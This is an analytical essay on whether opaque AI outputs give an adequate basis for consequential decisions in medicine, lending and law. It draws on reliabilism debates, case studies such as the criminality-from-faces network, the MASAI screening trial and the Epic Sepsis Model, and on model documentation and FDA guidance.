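# When an opaque AI output is an adequate basis for a consequential decision

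## What an opaque output is and what deciding on it involves

An output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person who does not know, and often could not know, how the system produced it. Most current systems produce opaque outputs because they are built by machine learning. Developers choose a general design and a training method, and training then sets the program's internal values, sometimes billions of them, by fitting patterns in data. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to estimate the risk of disease, and employers use them to filter job applications. Decisions in these settings are consequential, meaning that they seriously affect someone's health, liberty, money or opportunities, and somebody has to answer for them. Philosophers, lawyers and physicians disagree about what that person needs besides the output to make an informed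 decision.

A patient comes to an emergency department short of breath. The hospital's model processes the patient's record and displays only a 30% chance of pneumonia, without the findings that raised or lowered that figure. The physician must decide whether to start antibiotics, order more tests or look for another cause.

### Opaque to whom, and why

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 work on computer simulations in science. A process is opaque to a person at a particular time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applied the definition to machine learning. He pointed out that a system is opaque only relative to a person, and that because opacity is a lack of knowledge, the person can sometimes overcome it without any change to the system. For Zednik,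 an element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain the output, and which elements are relevant depends on the person's job. In a bank that scores loan risk by computer, the teller must know how to format a date of birth, while the engineer must know which internal variables carry the input to the output. A full list of those variables would be useless to the teller.

Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity, for processes that a person could not come to know, given the person's nature. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, restate both conditions in terms of justification. A person may lack access to a computation's steps or may be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time available. Durán and Formanek take "could not" in the everyday sense, as meaning that the person lacks the time and mental capacity. On this reading, a large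 neural network is essentially opaque to everyone, because its engineers can print out every number in it but nobody can follow the printout.

Opacity has several sources, which call for different remedies. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, adopts Jenna Burrell's division into deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and the complexity of the system itself. Disclosure remedies secrecy. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, gives the example of a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out why. Lack of training can be remedied by teaching, or by a colleague who can translate. Neither disclosure nor training removes the opacity that comes from complexity. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers with full access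 to the mechanism by which a network learns still do not understand its learning, so restricted access cannot be the only cause. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reconstructs Humphreys's later work on machine learning, which locates part of the difficulty in what the network has learned. Its representations are implicit and spread over many units, and they need not match any concept that a human expert uses. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, mention a practical obstacle: developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, before anyone could finish a full review of the old version.

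Müller and Zednik disagree about whether experts could ever remove this last kind of opacity. Müller holds that some of it is "deep" and would remain despite their best efforts. Zednik is more hopeful, because better tools of analysis let people do more in limited time and so make fewer things impossible for them. The answer matters a good deal to science but rather little to a physician who has minutes to decide and can't wait for a finding that would take a laboratory half a year.

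The philosopher Kathleen Creel draws a finer distinction that is more useful there. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises it, she separates knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code implements it, and knowing how a particular run went, including what data went in. A physician who knows nothing about the algorithm or the code can still find out that this run used last year's chest X-ray.

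### Advice and automated decisions

Some systems act on their outputs without anyone's approval, such as a lender's program that refuses applications. The pneumonia model only advises. The same opaque system can do either job, but the risks differ. Wood and Rebera imagine an object-recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a security officer has to decide how to respond, the officer can look at the video, see that there is no weapon, and decide not to act. If the same system is part of a weapon that selects and engages its own targets, there may be nobody who can intervene.

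Debates about medical AI often blur this difference. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explanations and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They object that many arguments for a requirement treat unexplained advice as an automated decision, or assume that a clinician who consults a model consults nothing else. The objection is logically sound, because the physician still has a stethoscope, an X-ray and the patient's own account. But it does not show that physicians use these once they have seen the model's output. Wood and Rebera themselves warn that a human's presence does not guarantee control, because the human may understand too little, react too slowly or fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated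 recommendation despite evidence against it. Many decision makers also lack the kind of separate evidence that let the officer in their example settle the matter at a glance.

### What each party needs to know

Three parties have a stake in the 30%. The decision maker is the person who receives the output and answers for what is done, here the physician. The affected person is the one the decision is about, here the patient. The responsible institution is the organisation that chose the system, put it into use and maintains it, here the hospital, with the model's supplier behind it.

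The decision maker must first know what the output means. Zednik's loan officer receives the value 0.794 and needs to know that it stands for a fairly high risk before using it sensibly. The physician needs to know whether 30% refers to pneumonia now or in the coming days, how well the model has done on similar patients, and on which patients it does badly. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, relay an anecdote about a cancer patient whose clinicians pressed her to accept another round of chemotherapy because a model predicted that it would make recurrence less likely. They could not tell her how the developers had trained the model, for which cancers it was most reliable, which factors it used, or when it was last evaluated. One anecdote cannot show how common this is, but these are questions that a clinician should be able to answer.

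Nobody can reasonably expect the people affected by a decision to check a model's reliability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) proposes that experts test and audit the model, and that the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so properly. Affected people themselves need either enough information about the decision to demand that the institution revoke it, which Huang and Grote call contestability, or guidance on how to get a better result next time, which they call recourse. People also ask about more than their own case. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, had 24 people, most of them without technical training, question a researcher about an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for the elderly, and then decide whether it should be adopted. Those who saw high risks wanted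 to know what the people deploying the system intended, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The sample is too small to show how widespread either concern is, but an account of the model's internal workings would not have answered the question about intentions.

The institution has to know whether the system works in its own wards and offices, and has to tell the decision maker what the output assumes. Theunissen and Browning illustrate this with a well-known neural network that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. Physicians thought this was a mistake, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the prediction was accurate, because hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia sooner and more aggressively, and the network had learned from the results of that treatment. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the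 case, concluded that physicians need explanations of such models. Theunissen and Browning reply that an explanation would only have identified asthma as the main factor, which was what puzzled the physicians. In their view, the physicians needed to know that the prediction assumed each patient would get the usual care. That reply is persuasive about what would have resolved the puzzle, but an explanation might still have been the quickest way to discover the puzzle.

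Institutions do not always specify who is responsible for what. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes legal liability, the treating clinician's responsibility, the hospital's governance and the vendor's obligations, and finds all four poorly specified. In one of its examples, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, but it remained unclear who was accountable for 12 missed cases.

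### Three meanings of an informed decision

Calling a decision based on an opaque output "informed" can mean that the decision maker is justified in believing the output, can notice when it is wrong, or can give reasons for her decision.

Justified belief requires good grounds for taking 30% as a fair estimate. Those grounds may come entirely from outside the model, from tests of its past performance. Durán and Formanek defend the view that such grounds are enough, which they call computational reliabilism.

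To notice an error, a person needs information about the present case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, requires that signs of the error be available in time and that the person be able to detect them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that the person must have the power to act on what they notice, by changing the output or stopping the system. An error in a probability is harder to notice than the error was for the officer with the video, because a patient who turns out not to have pneumonia does not refute a 30% estimate. The physician can still notice that the estimate uses a wrong input or leaves something out, such as a swollen leg that suggests a blood clot and that nobody has entered in the record.

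Müller observes that someone who asks why a bank refused them a credit card wants a justification, which a causal account of the refusal does not supply. That justification has to come from the people who use the system, who should be able to explain the decisions they made with its help. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) likewise distinguishes uncovering how a credit score arose from giving reasons that support it, and argues that an applicant needs the reasons to challenge the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a higher standard for public authorities. A reason that exists somewhere inside the system is not enough unless the people affected can understand it well enough to judge whether the authority is justified.

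*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which these diverge. Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and she wants to be present for a family milestone about six months away. Her physician, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option. An algorithm designed to maximize quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that counts both length and quality of life, recommends palliative care without giving reasons. Studies have shown that its recommendations lead on average to better outcomes than physicians' unaided judgment, so Bob follows its recommendation.

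Bob is justified in believing that palliative care will probably give Alice more quality-adjusted life-years. But he cannot tell whether this is one of the cases that the algorithm gets wrong. His only sign of an error is his own disagreement, which the studies give him grounds to discount. He also cannot give Alice reasons that bear on what she wants. The algorithm's figures may reflect severe suffering under chemotherapy, which she might accept to reach the milestone, or a forecast that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until then, which would remove her reason for wanting it.

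Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a patient like Alice needs more than good evidence that a recommendation suits her. They describe a physician who has known a patient for thirty years, picks the treatment that fits her values, and tells her simply to trust him. She has good grounds to believe him, but he has still made a decision that was hers to make. The argument works for choices that depend on a patient's values. It is weaker where everyone agrees on the goal, as with a test for a treatable infection.

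In practice, too, a good detection rate has failed to improve decisions. Hildt describes a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more arrests than human dispatchers did, and did so faster, with an only slightly lower rate of correct negatives. In a randomised trial with live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers without them. The alerts came without reasons, so dispatchers could not tell which were right. Hildt thinks it plausible that this made them reluctant to act, but no researchers have asked them, and the large number of false alarms may explain their reluctance just as well.

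### What can come with an output

The hospital could supply several things along with the bare 30%. A track record reports how the model did on earlier patients, for example how many of those with a figure near 30% turned out to have pneumonia. Documentation describes what the model is for, which data its makers used and where they tested it; a common format is the model card, a short document that accompanies the model. A statement of uncertainty shows how firm the estimate is, for example by giving a range from 20% to 40%. An explanation offers some account of why the output came out as it did, and there are four main types:

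- A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. It might show that low blood oxygen raised the patient's figure and a normal temperature lowered it. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, compute such scores, and a heat map displays them as colours on an image.
- A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the output. Huang and Grote's example is a loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher.
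- A written explanation is a rationale in ordinary language, usually the product of a language model. It might read: "The cough and raised white cell count suggest infection, but the clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely."
- A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. For the breathless patient it might go through heart failure, a blood clot and pneumonia in turn before arriving at 30%.

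Any of these can read well and still lack faithfulness, meaning that it doesn't describe what actually produced the 30%. Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can follow them from input to output. Hildt includes among these decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple questions, such as whether the patient's temperature is above 38 degrees. If the tree is short enough for the physician to read, its output is not opaque to her.

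## Relying on an output because the system is reliable

Most systems in use are far too large for anyone to read the way a physician reads a short decision tree. Some philosophers argue that nobody needs to read them. They think a person may believe an opaque output if there is good evidence that the system is usually right, just as she may believe a thermometer without knowing how it was built.

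### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued for this position in 2019 by pointing to medical practice. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. Physicians' own judgment is often opaque as well. A clinician who adjusts a treatment for a patient older or sicker than those in the trials draws on associations she may be unable to state, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently.

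London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know the relevant causes well enough that an explanation of why a bridge will bear a load is good evidence that it will. Medical theories are much less complete, and plausible ones have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed that this was false. London concludes that careful testing is often better evidence in medicine than a good explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models would harm patients. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and he wants trials comparing it with standard care before hospitals adopt it.

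The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it supports less than it seems to. Drug trials measure how patients fare on the drug. Many tests of AI systems only count the model's correct answers on stored records, which is closer to showing that a drug kills bacteria in a dish. The Copenhagen system for emergency calls did well on recordings but then made no significant difference to what dispatchers recognised. Aspirin is also the same in every hospital, but a model's accuracy depends on the local patients and records and can change whenever the developer updates it. London's argument therefore applies to opaque systems that researchers have tried out in use, and he calls for such trials himself. It gives much less support to systems that have only scored well on stored records.

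### Two definitions of justified belief

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out the disagreement as a choice between two definitions. Advocates of transparency hold that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and if the person has reasons to accept that account. Durán's own view, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. (For a probability such as the 30% chance of pneumonia, this has to be a matter of calibration: about 30 in 100 such patients should turn out to have it.)

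Durán adds that reliability is a propensity, not just a tally of past successes. A reliable system would usually give the right result over an appropriate range of cases, including ones it has not yet processed.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that requiring transparency as well as reliability only moves the problem. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque system to classify skin lesions and adds a second program, which displays the size, shape and colour of a mole as the grounds for each classification. The physician now needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly. But the second program is also an algorithm, usually an opaque one, and it may leave out variables that mattered.

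This is a fair point about explanations that one program generates for another, but it does not apply to a model that a person can read directly. It also proves rather little on Durán and Jongsma's own terms, since tests could show that the explaining program is reliable, and the physician would then be justified in believing its explanations. They partly accept this, because they would count information about a system's inner workings as one more sign of its reliability.

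Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so a decision maker has to go by such signs. Durán calls them reliability indicators and sorts them into three types:

- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, the handling of data, tests on data unlike the training data, and the past success of the methods used. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.
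- Scientific practice covers how far developers have built established concepts, theories and expert knowledge into the system. BenevolentAI, which picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, used a map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a version that finds the same drug by correlation alone. He thinks researchers should not believe its output until they have compared it with what they know about the disease and run clinical trials.
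- The social construction of reliability covers the debate, experiment and replication through which a community comes to accept or reject a system. After the baricitinib result, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in immunodeficient patients. The team behind the result largely accepted the warning, and later laboratory tests supported the original finding.

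Durán holds that no single indicator of reliability is enough, that each indicator's weight depends on the setting, and that old indicators can lose their force. He leaves open how to rank them and what to do when they conflict, which is a serious gap for anyone applying the theory. Hospitals, for example, are often offered very accurate systems with little scientific basis, and they cannot use computational reliabilism to decide whether to buy them.

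### The network that sorted ID photos

Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a neural network that sorted photographs of men into criminals and non-criminals. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, which Wu and Zhang (2016) published together with their original study, describes how they trained the network. They collected 1,856 ID photos of Chinese men between 18 and 55 without facial hair or scars, 730 of them labelled as criminals. The network classified 89.51% of the photos correctly.

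Durán mistakenly gives the figure as about 95%. The number he cites, 0.954, is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen criminal higher than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups would give 1.

To check that the result was no fluke, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that a real difference separated the two sets of photos. They were probably right, but the difference need not have been in the faces. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that the two sets came from different sources. The non-criminals' photos came from the internet, and most were portraits taken for the websites of law firms, estate agents and other organisations. The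 criminals' photos were government ID portraits that police authorities had published or supplied. Any consistent difference between these sources would perfectly predict the label. Random labelling could not expose this problem, because it breaks the link between label and source as well as the link between label and face.

In further checks, Wu and Zhang added visual noise to hide the traces of particular cameras. At the highest noise level, the network's accuracy fell to about 77%, while simpler programs that used only the positions of points on the face stayed between about 77% and 79%. These results are evidence that the camera is not the whole explanation, but the checks did not address differences between the people in the photos. Wu and Zhang concede that they could not control for social class and that accuracy would probably drop if they did.

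Another team made a more extreme version of the same mistake and reported 97% accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues found that every "criminal" image in that study was a digital photograph of a printed police mugshot, taken with the same model of camera, while the other images showed live people photographed with various cameras. The network may have learned only to recognise pictures of prints.

Even with better photos, the label "criminal" would have had no clear meaning. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five pictures of one man: before he has ever thought of a crime, after he has decided to commit one, after he has committed it, in prison, and after his release. Nobody can say at which point his face should become a criminal's. What counts as a crime also varies. Marijuana, for example, is legal in some American states but not in others. Of the 730 people Wu and Zhang labeled criminals, 330 were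 wanted suspects. They later called taking court convictions at face value "a serious oversight."

The explanation available in this case made the result look more scientific but gave no reason to believe it. Wu and Zhang used a separate method to find the facial regions that best distinguished the groups, and reported that the criminals' upper lips were on average 23% more curved and the inner corners of their eyes about 6% closer together. Durán does allow that a different explanation might have shown that the network was ignoring everything relevant to crime.

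Durán objects that Wu and Zhang showed that the network sorts photos as intended, and took this to justify the belief that a given man is a criminal, although nothing connected the network with what psychologists and criminologists know about crime. Bowyer and colleagues' account suggests a simpler objection, which a reliabilist can also accept. The network was 90% accurate on one collection of photos, but there was no reason to expect the same accuracy for men whose pictures all came from the same place, so its good record did not demonstrate a propensity to be right.

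Even if the accuracy did carry over, a positive output would still be wrong nearly every time, as Wu and Zhang calculated in reply to journalists alarmed by their result. They assumed that the network would flag 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and put the crime rate in China at 0.36%. Of 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals, and the network would flag about 320 of them. It would also flag about 6,975 of the other 99,640, so only 4.39% of the flagged men would be criminals. This was not apparent in the tests because nearly 40% of the men in the test collection were labelled as criminals. Wu and Zhang say they strongly oppose any practical use of the method.

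### What strong evidence looks like

Breast screening is a much better case. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI system. The system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious findings. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0, a difference of about one cancer for every 700 women. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

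Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that come to light between rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if it could not plausibly raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 falls just inside that margin. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and the researchers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), say it "was not powered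 to show superiority". Gommers and colleagues also found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers present, against 73.8% without it, and that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, and it tested only one AI system in one national programme. Within those limits it is very good evidence, and relying on it does not require knowing how the system reads an image. However, the trial tested a whole arrangement in which radiologists still read the images. Its results justify a screening programme in adopting that arrangement, but a radiologist cannot use them to judge how likely a particular mark is to be cancer.

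A trial of screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, comes closer to testing the outputs alone, because the system worked without a specialist to check it. Sánchez reports that among 900 people with diabetes, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration. It missed about 13 of every 100 people who had the disease and wrongly flagged about 9 of every 100 who did not. A clinic can decide whether those error rates are acceptable for a screening test, but they don't show whether the patients kept more of their sight.

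The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen when nobody collects such evidence. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was only 0.63. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rank the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how badly it performed. Sánchez attributes this to their seeing alerts one patient at a time, which does not let them judge how a model performs across a population.

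A reliabilist can correctly say that nobody was justified in relying on this model, because it was never reliable. But that would not have helped a physician in one of those hospitals, who had every outward sign that her colleagues and her institution accepted the model. Acceptance by a community is one of Durán's indicators, and here it was worthless. He means acceptance after testing and debate, and this case is a good reason to insist on that condition, because widespread use shows only that many institutions have bought the same product.

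### Whether the average holds for this patient

A system's overall accuracy may not apply to the particular patient or applicant a decision maker is considering. Suppose a model is right for 92% of the patients in a group that makes up 95% of the total, and for 52% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%, and a decision maker who knows only that figure can't tell that the model's output is hardly better than a coin toss for patients in the smaller group.

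Reliabilists reply by narrowing the claim. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had done well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgment of local clinicians. The remedy is to test the system in the hospital that will use it, on the kinds of patients treated there. All medical evidence has this limitation, since drug trials also report averages over people who differ from the patient being treated.

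This is a good reply up to a point, but narrower groups soon contain too few past cases. A hospital with 20 earlier patients of a rare type could not tell a model that is right half the time from one that is right 70% of the time. It would expect 10 correct answers from the first and 14 from the second, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. However narrow the groups, the record also leaves out any fact about this patient that nobody entered, such as a swollen leg.

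*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* defends relying on opaque methods, but only where other methods provide an independent check on the results. Radio telescopes sample a black hole so sparsely that very different images fit the same data, and astronomers must use algorithms to help choose among them. The paper argues that these algorithms could include opaque machine learning, and that explanations are largely unnecessary where independent checks exist. In a hospital, an X-ray or a blood test can sometimes provide such a check. A parole board has no similar way to check a prediction of reoffending before it decides.

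### When the target is a poor stand-in

A system can also be accurate about the wrong thing. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial program that selected patients for additional care. The audit used the records of 49,618 people at an American hospital. The program was accurate by the standard its developers had set, but it used past spending on a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients. When the auditors replaced spending with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the proportion of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

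The reliabilist answers that reliability always concerns a particular claim. A hospital could be justified in believing that a patient would cost little, but not in concluding from this that the patient was fairly well. London applies the same reasoning to the pneumonia model that gave asthmatics a low risk of death. A hospital could use the model's scores to find patients who might need more than standard care, but not to judge how ill patients were before treatment.

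### When the decision maker disagrees

Suppose a specialist favours one treatment and an opaque system recommends another. She could ask a colleague for reasons and weigh them, but she cannot question the system, so she does not know how far its output should change her mind. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this the reconciliation problem and credits it to earlier work by Krishnan.

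Reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever party is more reliable. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems come to outperform practitioners, practitioners will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems. Hatherley objects that people rarely know which party is more reliable. The system may do better across the whole population while the physician does better among local patients or those with a particular disease, and it is not obvious which group to use for the comparison.

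His claim that systems are hardly ever clearly superior is becoming hard to defend. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4, which much stronger language models have since replaced, scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while physicians with conventional resources scored 74%. But his point about levels of comparison still holds, and there is a further difficulty even when everyone knows who is better on average.

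If a system is right 90% of the time, a physician is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two equally likely answers they disagree in 26% of cases. The system is right and the physician wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse is true in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the system is therefore right in 18 of 26 cases, or about 69%. Deferring to the system is still the better choice, but it is much riskier than one would expect from the 90% figure. If the physician has seen something that the system lacked, she may be more likely to be right.

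The reliabilist can reply that this calls for a better record, not an explanation. A hospital could note each disagreement and check later whether the physician or the system was right. Sánchez proposes that researchers evaluate rates of disagreement and override as safety indicators. A record of which was right would give the physician the number she needs, at least for common kinds of disagreement, but there would still be too few past cases of rare ones.

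### From justified belief to justified action

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable output settles what to do. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby, and physicians who all believe the output still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, for safety's sake. Others would wait for symptoms, also for safety's sake, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

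Two physicians can accept the same 20% estimate of a patient's risk of infection and still disagree about whether to treat. A physician who thinks leaving an infection untreated is ten times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics should treat whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, and so should treat this patient. One who thinks it is only twice as bad should wait until the risk exceeds 1 in 3. A more reliable algorithm would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how bad each error would be.

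In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with this gap between belief and action. Durán and Jongsma address this gap by requiring physicians and patients to deliberate about the output. They propose that systems rank several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each, instead of naming one. The physician must then explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, but not how the algorithm works. They also think she can be responsible for the result, as she is when she relies on an MRI scanner she does not fully understand.

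This works well when the output is a fact the patient can use, such as a risk of infection. It works less well when the output is a recommendation, because a recommendation already contains a judgment about what matters. Alice, the cancer patient with a family milestone ahead of her, needed the forecasts behind the recommendation: how long she would probably live with and without chemotherapy, and how ill the treatment would make her. A hospital could supply those forecasts from an entirely opaque system, provided it had tested the forecasts too.

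## What documentation must tell the decision maker

Test results help a physician only if she knows what the developers tested and how closely her own patients resemble the people in the tests. She gets this information, if at all, from a document that accompanies the model. A single document can cover every patient the model will assess, which saves the developer work but means that the document contains nothing about any particular patient.

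### What each item is for

Proposals for such documents differ in length and layout but call for much the same contents. Each item guards against a particular mistake:

- The intended use defines the output and the decision it should inform. Without it, a reader may take the answer to one question as the answer to another, as happened when a forecast of spending served as a measure of illness.
- The population is the group of people for whom the developer built and tested the model. A physician who knows that the tests included only adults will not apply the model to a child.
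- The inputs are the facts the model uses. A physician who does not know them may count a fact twice, for example by raising the estimate because of low blood oxygen that the model has already taken into account. She may also assume that the model has considered something it never received.
- A description of the training data shows where the examples and their labels came from, so that a reader can ask whether a pattern belongs to the disease or only to the records. A note on how hospitals had treated the asthmatics in the data would have cleared up the puzzle of their low predicted risk.
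- Validation results by subgroup and site keep a reader from applying an average to a group for which the model does much worse, or American results to Danish patients. Each figure also needs the number of patients behind it.
- A list of known failures saves a physician from rediscovering, at a patient's expense, what the developer already knows.
- The version number and date tie the test results to one particular program. Without them, a hospital may rely on evidence about a model it no longer runs.

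### Model cards, labels and instructions for use

The current formats date from 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet records why and how people collected the data, what it contains, and which uses would be unsuitable. A year later Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed the equivalent for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a page or two long, and its most important feature is that it breaks performance down by group, and by combinations of groups, instead of giving one overall figure.

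Both formats suit engineers and buyers better than a physician on a ward. In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University designed a one-page "model facts" label for clinicians, using a sepsis model as their example. The label summarizes the tests, gives directions for use, and warns when not to use the model.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide such a document, in the form of instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may do harm, the changes the supplier has planned, and the maintenance it needs. But the Act requires results for particular groups and information about the data only "when appropriate", although these are the hardest items for a reader to find out for herself. The instructions are addressed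 to the deployer, which in the running example is the hospital, so whether they reach the physician depends on the hospital. Other articles deal with human oversight and with explanations to the people affected.

### The American test for clinical software

In the United States, good documentation can help exempt software from regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support programs from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026; transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not process medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines. It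 must support a health professional's judgement with recommendations, without replacing or directing it. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's advice on the fourth condition is not binding, and a maker may meet the condition in another way. Much of the advice matches the list above. The agency recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, and the required inputs and data quality. It also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including any groups for which performance is untested or varies widely. This applies however complex the software is, and even if its workings are a trade secret. The agency further recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient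 and flag any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Two examples in Innolitics' transcript show how much detail the FDA expects. In one, a program uses a woman's medical record, including her latest mammography report, to list follow-up options. It fails because clinicians cannot tell which facts in the record it considers, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables most influenced the recommendations. It fails even though the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly stated its purpose and users, and the decision is not urgent. The other program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because it neither supplies the full reports of those studies nor identifies which ones most closely match the patient.

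In the mammography case, the FDA seems to want more than a model card. The variables that matter most can differ from one patient to the next, so no document written in advance could list them for each patient. The developer would have to supply some explanation with each output.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The guidance is more permissive than its 2022 predecessor about software that offers one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA says such software still fails the third condition and so remains a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition, the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. Its examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

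This makes sense where a list would only add implausible alternatives. But someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and that will usually be the software's maker. If the maker is wrong, the physician sees no second option to remind her that there was a choice. The concession would not cover the algorithm that recommended palliative care for Alice, since chemotherapy was also reasonable for a patient with her aims.

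The FDA is much stricter about urgent decisions. It holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency links this to automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. Both errors are more likely under time pressure. More documentation cannot solve this problem, and the FDA rightly does not treat it as a labelling issue. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has moved the limit on urgent uses from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and has still not defined "time-critical".

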